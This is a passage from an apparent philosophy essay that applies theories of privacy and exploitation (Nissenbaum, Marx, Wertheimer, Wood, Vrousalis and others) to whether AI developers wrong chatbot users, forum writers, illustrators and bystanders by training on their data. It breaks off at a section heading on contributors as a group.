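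For Mühlhoff, a company's guess about a person violates her predictive privacy if it concerns something sensitive, the company makes it against her will or without her knowledge, and it could lead to unequal treatment. An insurer that wrongly guesses she is ill may still raise her premium, so the prediction can wrong her even when it is false.

Mühlhoff treats the prediction as a violation of the stranger's own privacy, although none of the original data was hers. She could not have prevented it by guarding her data more carefully, so he argues that people need collective protection as well as individual rights.

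Nissenbaum reaches a similar position through her theory of contextual integrity. If the norms allow a social network to learn a user's sexual orientation only when he chooses to state it, inferring it from his list of friends is a presumptive breach. Stricter norms about sensitive facts may even justify limits on the harmless-looking data that reveals them.

Medicine also relies on predictions from other people's data. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from the records of thousands of strangers, and the patient usually welcomes this. The objection is therefore to certain uses of a prediction, such as screening job applicants for depression by their writing style. Training a general-purpose model does not by itself make a prediction about anyone, though it makes such uses easier, and the developer may share the blame if it does nothing to prevent them.

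### Training that leaks nothing

Suppose a developer removed all these risks. Its model never repeats anyone's words or reveals a fact about anyone, and nobody can use it to infer anything about an individual. No employee reads the data, and the developer deletes its copy after training. The product and the profits stay the same.

Most of the bystander's complaint would disappear. She was afraid that strangers would learn about her illness, and now they couldn't. She might still dislike her message passing through a company's computers, but spam filters process private emails in a similar way and few people feel wronged by them. The chatbot user would also have little left to object to on privacy grounds.

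The illustrator would still lose the commissions, and she never wanted to keep her portfolio private. She put it online so that as many people as possible would see it. The forum writer would still have part of her complaint, because her posts reveal little about her and the platform would still have sold what she gave away. The speakers of the small language would still depend on an outside company's model.

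Contextual integrity can explain more of what remains than the control account can. Nissenbaum judges privacy by whether information flowed appropriately, and the bystander's message went from her friend to a company she had not chosen. A defender of this view can therefore say that a presumptive breach took place even if the model never reveals anything. Software tests that look only for leaks would not detect that breach. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, criticise research on language models for leaving out the values and goals that privacy norms support.

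The bystander's case looks weak, however, when the defender turns to those values and goals. Nissenbaum defends medical confidentiality partly because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Friends who knew nothing could leak would have no similar reason to stop confiding in each other.

The theory is more useful in the cases of the forum writer and the illustrator. Nissenbaum counts buying and selling among the terms on which information can be passed on, so she can distinguish giving a post to other forum members from selling it to a developer. If she adds a parameter for use, she can also distinguish showing pictures to possible clients from using them to build a substitute for the person who drew them. The second use defeats the purpose of putting a portfolio online. Mussgnug (2024) gives this answer some support in *Technology as uncharted territory*, where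 he argues that people who treat AI as new ethical ground ignore the norms of the settings in which they use it, and so can damage those settings.

The defender's answer describes the illustrator's complaint fairly well, but little of that complaint is about privacy. Nissenbaum's theory covers personal information, and a drawing of a dragon is not information about the woman who drew it. A defender could extend the theory to anything that people share under some norm, and then condemn the developer for breaking artists' norms of sharing. The philosopher Trystan Goetze appeals to those norms in arguing that AI art is theft. But the extended theory would no longer be a theory of privacy, and the defender would also have to explain why those norms should bind a competitor. A human rival could study the illustrator's portfolio, learn from it and undercut her without invading her privacy. If the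 developer wrongs her and the rival does not, the difference is probably in how the developer profits from her work, or in what it takes from her.

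## What does it mean to exploit someone?

If a company wrongs someone by the way it profits from her, even while respecting her privacy, the wrong is usually called exploitation. The word does not always imply blame. A chess player who exploits a weakness in her opponent's position does nothing wrong. A landlord who doubles the rent when he learns that his tenant is too ill to move also exploits a weakness, but most people would say he wrongs her. Philosophers mostly agree about examples like these, but they disagree about why exploitation is wrong in some cases and not in others.

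Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, a survey of the main theories, starts from a definition few would reject: one person exploits another when he benefits from a social relationship with her by taking advantage of her. Theorists disagree about what counts as taking advantage. Vrousalis tests their theories on a case he thinks is exploitation if anything is. A man is stuck in a pit, and a passer-by who could easily pull him out will do it only if the man pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract.

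Two terms make the theories easier to compare. The surplus is the total gain two parties make by dealing with each other. If I would sell my television for as little as $50 and you would pay as much as $100, a sale creates a surplus of $50, and a price of $75 splits it equally. The baseline is the situation we measure a person's gain or loss against. At $75, you are $25 better off than if we had never met, but you might be worse off than if I had charged a fair price.

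### Marx and unpaid labour

Marx thought that capitalists live off labour they do not pay for. In Vrousalis's version of his example, a worker's daily wage buys goods that take six hours of labour to produce, but her contract requires her to work for twelve. She works the other six hours for nothing. Marx called the ratio of unpaid to paid labour the rate of exploitation, which here is 100%. A medieval serf could see when he was working on his lord's land and when on his own, but the factory worker can't see the division because she appears to be paid for every hour.

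According to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Marx wanted to explain how a class system could survive once everyone was legally free. The worker accepts her employer's terms because she owns no means of production, such as land or machines, and would starve if she did not work for someone who does. She still receives a wage, which is why the philosopher Nancy Fraser distinguishes exploitation from expropriation.

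Marx based his calculation on the labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity is worth the amount of labour socially necessary to produce it. Most economists have rejected this theory since the 1870s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives several reasons. An hour of skilled work and an hour of unskilled work are not obviously amounts of the same thing. Land is valuable although nobody made it. If profit came only from labour, industries that employ many people and few machines would be the most profitable, but they are not. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff pointed out that one could build a formally identical theory with corn in place of labour.

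The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1979 that the charge of exploitation does not need the labour theory of value and is inconsistent with it. On that theory, a thing's value depends on how much labour it would take to make now, regardless of how much it took originally. Suppose a weaver spends ten hours on a blanket, and a new loom then cuts the time to one hour. The blanket is now worth one hour's labour, so her ten hours did not create its value. But she did create the blanket, which has value, and Cohen thought Marx's charge needed only the fact that the capitalist takes part of that value from her.

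Marx's definition still requires a forced transfer, which makes it both too narrow and too broad. A worker in a country with generous unemployment benefits is not forced to take a job, but an employer could still exploit her. Taxes that support disabled people who cannot work are a forced transfer for which the taxpayer gets no labour in return. As Vrousalis points out, the definition would then imply that the disabled poor exploit the able-bodied rich, which no Marxist would accept. If we drop the requirement of force and count every unequal exchange of labour as exploitation, people who accept gifts become exploiters.

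### Unequal property and past injustice

The economist John Roemer thought Marx had focused too much on the workplace and too little on who owned what before the work began. In one example, two farmers each have land that supports them decently without any work. The first farmer's land would yield far more if someone worked it, so he hires the second. The second farmer does all the work and ends up slightly better off, while the first takes most of the crop. Nobody forced the second farmer to accept, but Roemer still considered the deal exploitative, and he traced the wrong to the unequal distribution of land.

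Roemer's general test is to imagine a group withdrawing from society with its per-head share of the alienable assets, which are things one person can transfer to another, such as land, machinery and money. If the group would be better off and everyone else worse off, the others are exploiting it. We can describe other kinds of exploitation by changing what the group takes with it. Serfs, for example, were under what Roemer calls feudal exploitation, because they would have gained by leaving with only the land and labour they already had.

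In the best-known counterexample, the social theorist Jon Elster imagines two groups with equal assets who never trade. One is a puritan sect whose members work hard only because they enjoy seeing their lazy neighbours, whom they believe to be damned. The neighbours avoid hard work because they wrongly blame it for the puritans' grim lives. If the neighbours withdrew, they would be better off and the puritans worse off, so Roemer's test makes the puritans exploiters. To avoid such results, Roemer added that the exploiting group must dominate the other, but admitted he had no clear account of dominance. Critics replied that this condition has nothing to do with the unequal property that was supposed to explain the wrong.

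The liberal political philosopher Hillel Steiner looks at individual exchanges instead. On his account, one person exploits another if, because someone's rights were violated earlier, he gains more from their exchange and she gains less than they otherwise would have. Suppose an employer pays a worker $2 an hour. He exploits her if he can pay so little because he or somebody else unjustly deprived her of other work. If the wage is low only because many people have the same skills, and nobody has been treated unjustly, he doesn't exploit her, even if she can't live on it.

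In *Exploitation Takes Time*, Steiner distinguishes exploitation from theft. A robber takes something that belongs to his victim, but exploited people have no ownership rights in what their exploiters gain. In *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, Steiner (2017) adds that people can exploit others without intending to. An employer, for example, can benefit from an injustice without knowing about it.

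The man in the pit is a problem for this theory, since he may have fallen in through his own carelessness. One reply is that refusing easy help to someone in danger is itself an injustice. This deals with accidents, but less well with a man who jumped in on purpose and then changed his mind. The other reply is that taking advantage of people who are responsible for their own misfortune isn't exploitation. If rescuers always had to charge the normal price, people would have less reason to be careful, and others would bear part of the cost of their gambles. But this reply would let a rescuer charge the careless man any price. A better position is that a rescuer may charge him more than an innocent victim, up to a limit, though something other than past injustice would have to set that limit.

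The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has also objected that someone can profit from an injustice without exploiting its victim. If an arsonist burns down a woman's house, for example, a builder who charges her the normal price to rebuild it profits from the arson but doesn't exploit her. Steiner could reasonably answer that the arson brought the builder a job but did not worsen the terms on which he did it.

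### The water seller and the fair price

A simpler idea is that one person exploits another when they divide the surplus unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who gains $10 from each hour of a woman's work. She needs $2 an hour to subsist and has no other option, so he pays her $3. Of the $8 surplus, he keeps $7 and she gets $1. This unequal split seems to explain well what is wrong with her wage.

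But the explanation fails in a standard example of exploitation. A hiker is lost in the desert and dying of thirst, and a traveller offers her his spare bottle of water for $1,000. If she values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 by buying it. The traveller, to whom the bottle is worth almost nothing, gains about $1,000. The hiker therefore gets about 99.9% of the surplus, so if exploitation meant taking the larger share, she would be exploiting him.

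People in desperate need gain enormously from almost any deal that saves them. The worse a person's situation, the larger her share of the surplus tends to be, and the better an extortionate price looks when judged by that share.

The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining has a related weakness. Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains. Suppose a woman will sell her phone for no less than $100 and a buyer will pay no more than $200. If each dollar matters equally to both, Nash's solution is a price of $150, because gains of $50 each give the largest product. Now suppose she would accept $100 only because a thief has emptied her hotel room and she needs cash tonight. With more time she could have sold the phone for $1,000. Nash's solution is still $150, because it takes her desperation as given.

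The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996) compares prices instead of shares. For Wertheimer, a fair price is what the good would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. The idea is much older. Locke thought a merchant could charge the going rate for corn in a town close to famine, but it would be unjust to sell an anchor to the captain of a ship in distress for £5,000 if anchors normally cost £100. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, give the example of a hardware shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard. They contrast it with a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation. She does not exploit her patient, even though he is far more desperate than anyone who needs a shovel.

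Wertheimer can explain why the water seller is exploitative, because no competitive market would price a bottle of water at $1,000. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, uses the case to argue that unfairness cannot explain every instance of exploitation. That inference seems hasty, because the case shows only that unfairness is not always a matter of taking the larger share of the surplus.

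Wertheimer has more trouble with the market itself. People who forget their lunch will pay more for a sandwich because they are hungry, which is not unfair, so he has to say which pressures make a price unfair. Pressure and information may also be unjustly distributed in a market in ways that competition does not correct. Vrousalis imagines a society where women are plentiful and men scarce. Women work long hours raising babies for low pay, while men do little and earn high salaries. The market is perfectly competitive, so every price is fair by Wertheimer's standard, yet the men seem to exploit the women. Wertheimer conceded that a price can be unjust all things considered without being exploitative. He could say that about the women's wages, but then "exploitation" would no longer cover much of what people use the word to condemn.

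### Degradation and domination

The philosopher Allen Wood thought the deeper wrong was disrespect. In *Exploitation* (1995), he argues that to exploit a person is to make use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He thought this was shameful for the exploiter and degrading for the person exploited. Exploitation in this sense is usually wrong, but not by definition. Wood would say that the traveller in the desert treats the hiker's thirst as an opportunity when it ought to move him to help.

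Ruth Sample's theory is similar but more detailed about what respect requires. In *Exploitation* (2003) she argued that we can fail to respect a person by neglecting what she needs for her well-being, by taking advantage of an injustice she has suffered, or by treating as a commodity something about her that nobody should buy or sell. On her view, sweatshop owners clearly exploit their workers, because they profit from them while leaving their basic needs unmet.

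Critics often object to Sample that meeting basic needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair dealing. Two very poor people can trade without exploiting each other, even though neither can meet the other's needs. A rich man can sell his yacht to another rich man at an unfairly low price, even though both men's basic needs are met. One objection to Wood's definition is that it covers too much. A surgeon makes money from other people's liver disease, and we do not normally call this degrading.

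Vrousalis tries to solve the problem by defining exploitation in terms of domination. On his view, one person dominates another when he gets her to act for reasons that depend on his power over her, and he exploits her when he enriches himself by doing so. A good doctor also has power over her patients, but she uses it to help them act for the sake of their health, a reason that doesn't depend on her power.

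Vrousalis's main argument against rival theories adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Ant works all summer while Grasshopper lazes about. Without a deal, Ant's welfare in winter will be three, which is barely enough, and Grasshopper's will be two, which is misery. Ant sells Grasshopper food at a very high price, which raises Ant's welfare to twelve and Grasshopper's to three. Vrousalis stipulates that Ant still has less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper, so the deal is unobjectionable under a theory that judges only the distribution. Vrousalis thinks Ant exploits Grasshopper anyway, because Ant is no different from the passer-by at the pit. He concludes that a person can exploit someone without treating her unfairly.

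The philosopher Richard Arneson finds this hard to accept. A man who sells sandwiches uses a customer's hunger to make a profit, and Arneson sees nothing wrong with that unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis could reply that a customer who can walk to the next shop doesn't depend on the seller. But suppose the village has only one shop, and it charges the same prices as shops elsewhere. The customer depends on the owner completely, yet it would be odd to accuse him of exploiting her. His power would matter more if he used it to raise the price or make her beg for her lunch, but then unfairness or degradation would again explain the wrong.

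Some philosophers accept both explanations. Susser, following Zwolinski, defines exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. This definition fits more of the examples than either idea alone, but it leaves open what the two kinds of wrong have in common. Snyder writes in *Exploitation without Fairness* (2024) that philosophers have relied mostly on fairness when discussing practical cases.

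### Exploitation built into institutions

Most of these examples involve two people and a bargain. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, argues that exploitation is also a relation between social groups, in which the results of one group's labour steadily go to another. Her main examples concern women and racial minorities, whose position she thought Marx's theory of class could not fully explain. In much of the world's farming, men sell the goods that women produce and often keep all the income. Young also includes emotional support within the family and menial work by Black and Latino Americans, which raises the status of the people they serve.

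Young thought people could keep this process going without intending to, by doing their jobs and following ordinary customs. If a government moved wealth from the group that benefits to the group that works, but left the customs and the division of labour as they were, the first group would begin to benefit from the second group's work again. She therefore thought that redistribution could not end exploitation without changes in who does which work and who makes the decisions.

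Young's approach can account for patterns that no single bargain reveals, but it makes it harder to say whom to blame. A man whose wife does all the housework benefits from an old and widespread arrangement, but it doesn't follow that he exploits her to the same degree as a man who demands it. *Structural Exploitation* (Zwolinski 2011) examines whether unjust institutions make a sweatshop's dealings with its workers exploitative. Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when unjust background conditions bring it about. He thinks structural injustice matters, but as a different complaint from the charge that a particular sweatshop exploits its workers. He concludes that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in deciding whether that charge is true, and that it typically gives the owners no special responsibility.

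Others think individual exploitation is harder to separate from structural injustice. Kuch argues that markets allow, encourage and pressure people to exploit one another. An employer who pays fair wages may lose business to one who does not. If so, condemning individual employers without changing the conditions of competition would do little good. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) likewise criticises philosophers who define exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice becomes irrelevant.

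Benjamin Ferguson thinks unfair deals are so common that the parties often can't tell which of them is gaining too much. He counts someone who gains unfairly as an exploiter only if that person believes, or ought to believe, that his gains wrong the other party. A slaveholder who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races would still be an exploiter, because he was negligent in ignoring the evidence against it. Steiner would also call an employer an exploiter for benefiting from an injustice he could not have known about, but Ferguson would not.

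### How a deal can be wrong if both sides gain

Exploitation does not always leave its victim worse off. Vrousalis describes two people who each get 5 units of goods from shared land. One of them fences it off and hires the other, who does all the work. Production rises sharply, and the owner ends up with 100 units and the worker with 6. The worker has 1 unit more than before, but 47 fewer than the 53 she would have had if they had split the new surplus equally. She might also fully understand and accept the terms.

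But if the owner had no duty to hire her, it is puzzling that hiring her on bad terms can be wrong. Wertheimer called the principle behind this puzzle the nonworseness claim. It states that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone if you have a right to leave her alone, you both gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. We do not usually blame someone who stays at home after a hurricane, so it would seem strange to blame someone who drives in with generators and sells them at three times the normal price to people who are glad to have them. In *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, Barnes describes how defenders of sweatshops use the same reasoning.

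Most philosophers who write on exploitation reject the claim. Their most direct reply is that some duties are conditional. Nobody has to adopt a dog, but anyone who does has to feed it properly, even if it would have been hungrier in the street. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) defends a similar duty for employers, arguing that a sweatshop owner owes his workers a non-exploitative wage even though he was free not to employ them. This reply preserves the intuition that exploitation is wrong, but it also has the uncomfortable implication that if fair wages would leave the owner with too little profit to stay open, he can do his duty by closing the factory, which would leave his workers worse off.

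*Exploitation, Social Justice* raises another possible reply, which accepts that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them and concludes that neglect is worse than we thought. On this view, people who could easily have helped after the hurricane but stayed at home are in no position to condemn the man with the generators. The reply is persuasive for the passer-by at the pit, who plainly has no right to walk away. It is less persuasive for ordinary business, because few people think a company does wrong whenever it fails to open a factory in a poor country.

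Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, separates whether exploitation is wrong from whether anyone should stop it. An employer may wrong his workers by underpaying them, and a government may still have good reason not to shut him down. The nonworseness claim probably owes much of its appeal to confusing these two questions. Wood similarly warned that a ban could leave vulnerable people worse off than exploitation does, and he suggested giving them resources so they would not have to accept bad offers.

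Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, raises a different challenge, based on consent rather than a comparison with neglect. Suppose a worker has a claim to fair pay. Ferguson argues that if the worker validly consents to less, she waives that claim, and her employer does not wrong her by paying less. On this view, exploitation is wrongful only if her consent is defective.

One objection is that workers may be unable to waive their claim to fair pay, just as they cannot sign away a legal minimum wage. Ferguson replies that such a right would have to protect the worker's interests, and an unfair job serves those interests better than no job. If her interests do not give her a right to be hired, he doubts that they can justify refusing, on her behalf, terms she would accept. He also points out that we let adults buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse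 off, as long as they validly consent.

Vrousalis offers a case that is awkward for this argument. Charlotte is in love with Werther and gives him everything she has. He feels nothing for her, but he is flattered, so he accepts her gifts and does not discourage her. Vrousalis stipulates that her consent is free, rational and informed, and he thinks Werther exploits her anyway. Ferguson could agree that Werther behaves badly, but he would have to blame something other than the uneven exchange, such as cruelty. That explanation is plausible enough for Werther, but less so for a courteous employer who pays as little as he can get away with. In the employer's case, the dispute depends on how much economic pressure a person can be under before her consent stops being valid.

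### Exploiting someone without harming or meeting them

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg had a broader idea of exploitation than any of these writers. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988) he held that one person exploits another whenever he turns some characteristic of hers to his own advantage. This can happen without harming her interests and with her full consent, and even without any dealings between them. Feinberg's example of what he called harmless parasitism is a driver in dense fog who finds his way by following the tail lights of the car in front. He benefits from the other driver, who loses nothing and may never notice him.

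Feinberg also thought that when both sides gain from a deal, neither gains at the other's expense. Wertheimer and Zwolinski disagree. The customer who pays $30 for a shovel is better off than she would be without one, but every dollar above the fair price goes from her to the shop. This is a good answer when there is a price, but it does not apply to the drivers, who made no bargain and so have no fair price to compare with what happened.

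Philosophers who define exploitation as an unfair exchange would say that the driver behind exploits nobody, which fits the fact that he seems to have done nothing wrong. But using people without dealing with them is not always innocent. A photographer might secretly take pictures of a family weeping at a funeral and sell them abroad, where nobody knows the family. The family would never find out or lose any money, and would have made no agreement with him, but most people would still say that he had used them badly. Wood's account can explain the difference, since the photographer profits from the family's grief, while the driver takes advantage of nobody's vulnerability.

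## Are the people whose data trains AI being exploited?

Most AI developers, like the photographer at the funeral, have never dealt with the people they profit from. But philosophers have mostly discussed digital exploitation in cases where the two sides deal with each other. Susser, for example, asks whether companies take advantage of people in an unfair or degrading way through gig work, personalised pricing and targeted advertising.

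Ride-hailing apps set drivers' pay with algorithms that drivers can't inspect. The companies also charge high fees and leave drivers to pay for insurance and maintenance. Susser thinks this is exploitation if drivers depend on the income, but perhaps not if they only want some extra cash. In the pricing case, online shops use personal data to estimate the most a customer would pay and charge her that. Their algorithms can also encourage her to overestimate how much she will use the product, as people do when they join a gym in January.

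Advertising is the closest of the three to AI training. A company offers a free service, collects data about its users and charges advertisers to target them. Users can accept the terms or go without, but someone whose job requires Google Docs has little choice. Susser leaves open who loses. Shoshana Zuboff, the best-known critic of "surveillance capitalism", thinks the money comes from users, because the ads steer what they buy. Tim Hwang, who has written about the online advertising market, thinks targeted ads mostly don't work. If he is right, advertisers are paying for everyone else's free services and getting little in return.

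Susser argues that people can agree to a deal, gain from it and still be wronged. A company exploits someone if she accepts unfair terms only because she has no decent alternative, and the company could give her the same benefits on better terms. Companies often answer their critics by pointing out that users choose the service and benefit from it, but users can be exploited even so.

That argument could apply to a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations, but other parts of Susser's case do not fit AI training. A driver may need her fares to pay the rent, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch training off and keep using the chatbot. Advertisers use a person's data to influence that person, but a developer uses it to improve a product for everyone. The illustrator, unlike drivers, shoppers and chatbot users, never dealt with the company that used the data.

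### The chatbot user's deal in numbers

Suppose the chatbot is worth $20 a month to its user and costs the developer $2 a month to run. The user's conversations are worth $10 a month to the developer as training data, and he values the privacy he loses by disclosing them at $3 a month. He gains $17 a month and the developer gains $8, so the surplus is $25.

An equal split would give each side $12.50. If exploitation meant taking more than half of the surplus, the user would be exploiting the developer and ought to pay it $4.50 a month. The thirsty hiker case has the same odd result, for the same reason.

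Wertheimer would compare the deal with one in a competitive market where users knew what their data was worth. Developers competing for conversations would raise their offers until they made no profit. The user would then get the chatbot free and $8 a month in cash, so by this standard the actual deal underpays him by $8 a month.

But the $2 covers only the cost of running the chatbot. The developer also has to recover what it spent on research and training, and if that came to $8 a month per user, it would have nothing left to pay him. The $10 is also an average. A developer with a hundred million users could lose one without its model getting worse, so even in a competitive market it would pay almost nothing for one person's conversations.

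Benn and Lazar make a similar point in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* about the data behind targeted advertising and recommendations. They compare the data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with millions of people owning one piece each and many duplicates of every piece. A collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what the finished puzzle is worth, then spends a great deal on assembling it. Because no single piece is worth much, it is not obvious that he exploits any of the sellers. A critic might instead compare the company to an art collector who buys a masterpiece cheaply from an owner who doesn't know its value, but Benn and Lazar prefer the puzzle comparison. They think free access to digital services can be a fair exchange for an individual's data, and they point out that free access helps people with little money to spare.

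They also argue that data about someone's behaviour online does not belong to him alone, since he and the service produce it together. But they accept that people may have a stronger claim over sensitive data and over things they produce by themselves. The chatbot user may have this stronger claim over the account of his marriage, since it is sensitive and he wrote it himself.

Wood would ask whether the developer takes advantage of a vulnerability, and the answer does not depend on these sums. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests that people may tell a chatbot more because it seems sympathetic, patient and nonjudgmental. Few people find it degrading that a divorce lawyer makes money from unhappy marriages. But if she used her clients' confessions as material for a self-help book, they would have good reason to object, even if nobody could recognise them in it. Training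 is more like writing the book than giving legal advice, because its purpose is to improve the developer's later products.

Vrousalis distinguishes the weakness that makes exploitation possible from what the exploiter gets out of it. A pimp, for example, uses a woman's poverty to profit from her sexuality. The chatbot user's weakness may be only that he never looks at his settings, which is much less serious than poverty. But the developer gets a record of his most private troubles. On Wood's view, a developer that counts on people not noticing the setting is probably exploiting them, though not very gravely.

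By Vrousalis's own test, the developer exploits the user only if it dominates him and profits from doing so. The user can switch training off or move to a competitor, so on this view the developer is not exploiting him. *Exploitation and Surveillance Capitalism*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that "Big Data" companies do benefit from dominating the people whose data they hold. That is more plausible for a social network that holds someone's contacts and photographs than for one of several competing chatbots.

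### What a free chatbot is worth and what refusing costs

Many people value chatbots highly. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in 2025 that American users would want $98, on average, to give up generative AI tools for a month. They estimated the total benefit to Americans in 2024 at $97 billion. A minority of heavy users could be raising the average, and a typical user of a free chatbot might value it at much less. Still, the $20 in the example is not unreasonably high.

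However, these estimates compare having a chatbot with not having one. Users can also keep the same chatbot and switch training off.

| Arrangement | User's monthly gain | Developer's monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $0 | $0 |
| Chatbot with training on | $17 | $8 |
| Chatbot with training off | $20 | −$2 |

When the user leaves training on, he and the developer are both better off than if he had no chatbot. But he is $3 worse off, and the developer $10 better off, than if he had the same chatbot with training off. The free service is not really payment for his data, because he could have it without handing the data over.

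The developer could fairly reply that if every user switched training off, it would lose $2 a month on each of them and could not keep the chatbot free. That is a good reason to ask users to contribute, or to charge those who refuse, but not to rely on their overlooking the setting. If the developer wrongs the user, it does so mainly by taking advantage of his inattention, and a clear question at sign-up would remove most of the complaint.

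Refusing is harder elsewhere. Gemini users who refuse lose some features, and in late 2024 most users of Meta's chatbot had no opt-out. Employees may have even less choice. One of the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) said the company could do "whatever they want with our code", so staff could not really refuse to let it train on their work. All the interviewees wanted payment if their work trained a model.

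*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) predicts that companies will almost inevitably make providing personal data a condition of using generative AI, because each company needs data to compete. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can still refuse. If developers imposed that condition, and people could not manage at work or school without a chatbot, Vrousalis's charge of domination would be much stronger.

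The forum writer is already closer to that position, since her platform can change how it uses her posts with little risk that she will leave. The platform ran the forum for years before it sold the archive, which suggests it could offer her the same benefits on better terms. By Susser's test, that is a reason to think the platform is exploiting her, although the platform might answer that it now needs the licence fee to keep the forum open.

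The platform could also say that she wrote her answers for free, and that accepting a gift is not exploitation. But she meant the gift for people with leaking taps. Susser gives the example of someone who spends a Saturday helping a friend move house, and gets good company and the satisfaction of doing a favour. If the helper later learned that the house belonged to a stranger and that his friend had charged for the job, he would probably feel used, even though he had enjoyed the day. The forum writer's complaint is similar, and it is mainly against the platform, since the developer did pay someone.

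### Can there be exploitation without an exchange?

The illustrator made no deal with the developer, which copied her portfolio without asking her consent or giving her anything in return. OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) notes that large-scale scraping has supplied widely used datasets, such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B, often without explicit consent or compensation. Critics also use the word "exploitation" for cases like this. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to companies that train on copyrighted work and so put creators' livelihoods at risk.

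But if there was no exchange, there was no price that could be unfair and no surplus to divide. Ferguson describes transactional exploitation as occurring in a discrete transaction, with an identifiable exploiter and victim. Benn and Lazar also define exploitation in terms of an agreement that is at least ostensibly voluntary. Vrousalis, like Steiner, treats theft as a different wrong from exploitation.

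Calling this exploitation does not seem to add anything to the critic's case, whether or not the illustrator has a right that developers not train on her pictures. If she has that right, they have violated it, and "theft" may be the better word. Goetze (2024) uses it in his title, *AI Art is Theft*. If she has no such right, the developer seems to have done nothing worse than a student who learns from her portfolio.

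One answer is that exploitation does not require an exchange. Slaves agree to nothing and are owed no payment under the slaveholder's rules, yet slavery is one of the clearest examples of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's definition of exploitation as the "harmful, merely instrumental utilization" of a person or her capacities for one's own advantage. That definition covers the illustrator if she loses commissions because AI was trained on her work.

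The slave's case does involve a very close relationship, though. Vrousalis thinks exploitation always requires a social relationship, but he understands this broadly and does not insist on a contract. The developer learns from the illustrator's pictures and sells a substitute to her clients, which connects the two fairly closely. Liyanage, Merlano and Parry (2026), in *Exploitation by Design?*, study creators and developers as parties to the same supply chain. The bystander has a much weaker connection to the developer, which does not know she exists and would not notice if her message were missing.

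Under Feinberg's definition, which requires no relationship between the two parties, the developer exploits the illustrator by using her skill for its own benefit. But the plumber who learns from the forum writer's answers also benefits from her skill, and he does nothing wrong. We still need to know what would make the developer's use of the illustrator's work different.

The illustrator has the kind of vulnerability Wood would look for, because she has to show her work to attract clients, and showing it publicly exposes it to scrapers. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, argues that many artists must choose between allowing training and giving up the visibility that a large platform provides. He was answering James McIntyre, who had suggested that artists could negotiate with the websites that host their work for protection. Bozenhard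 thinks only a few famous artists have enough influence to do that.

It is less clear that the developer takes advantage of this vulnerability. An employer profits from workers' desperation when he pays them less than he would have to pay anyone else. But the developer gets a struggling artist's pictures on the same terms as a rich hobbyist's, and it would scrape both even if neither needed clients. The platform is more plausibly the exploiter in Wood's sense, because artists' need for an audience keeps them there when it changes the terms.

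Wood's account also gives little reason to think the bystander is exploited. The photographer at the funeral wanted the family's grief because he was selling pictures of it. A developer has no particular interest in the bystander's illness, and a recipe might be just as useful for training. Pistilli and Trevelin observe that the people who bear the privacy risks of training are often not the ones who benefit. That is true of the bystander, whose friend got the advice. But people who live under a flight path also put up with noise for the benefit of passengers, and we would not normally say the passengers exploit them. The bystander's complaint is better understood as one about privacy.

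### Free riding on other people's work

The illustrator's complaint may be about free riding, which means enjoying something that other people pay for without paying a fair share. Prindle Institute (2025) suggests that free riding often describes artists' objections better than copyright infringement does, because developers use the artists' images without compensation in a way that threatens the artists.

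Not all free riding is wrong. Someone who enjoys a neighbour's garden from the street owes her nothing. But a passenger who dodges his bus fare acts wrongly, because he uses a service that depends on passengers paying and leaves the others to cover the cost. So we need to ask whether training on art is more like looking at the garden or dodging the fare.

Artists have an informal arrangement in which they learn from one another's pictures for free, and most eventually make pictures that others can learn from. A student who studies an illustrator's portfolio joins this arrangement, even if she later becomes a competitor. An AI developer trains a model on the work of far more artists than any student could study, then sells a product that may leave fewer people able to make a living from drawing.

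Developers can reply that they contribute too. An image generator lets people who can't draw make pictures, and some artists use it in their own work. This is a real benefit, but artists who contributed nothing to the training data also get it, so it is a poor substitute for paying those who did. It also does not replace the commissions that allowed the illustrator to keep producing new work. Developers have a practical reason to want that work to continue, since the OECD reports that industry leaders are warning of "peak data".

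Free riding therefore explains fairly well what is wrong in the illustrator's case, without requiring an exchange, and it explains part of what is wrong in the forum writer's. It is doubtful that free riding is also exploitation. Some philosophers define exploitation as a kind of parasitism, but Vrousalis objects that this definition, like Marx's, would count disabled people supported by taxes as exploiters. A profitable developer can afford to pay, so it lacks their excuse. But the example suggests that we can accuse someone of free riding without accusing them of exploitation, and the artists may need to make only the first accusation.

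### Contributors as a group

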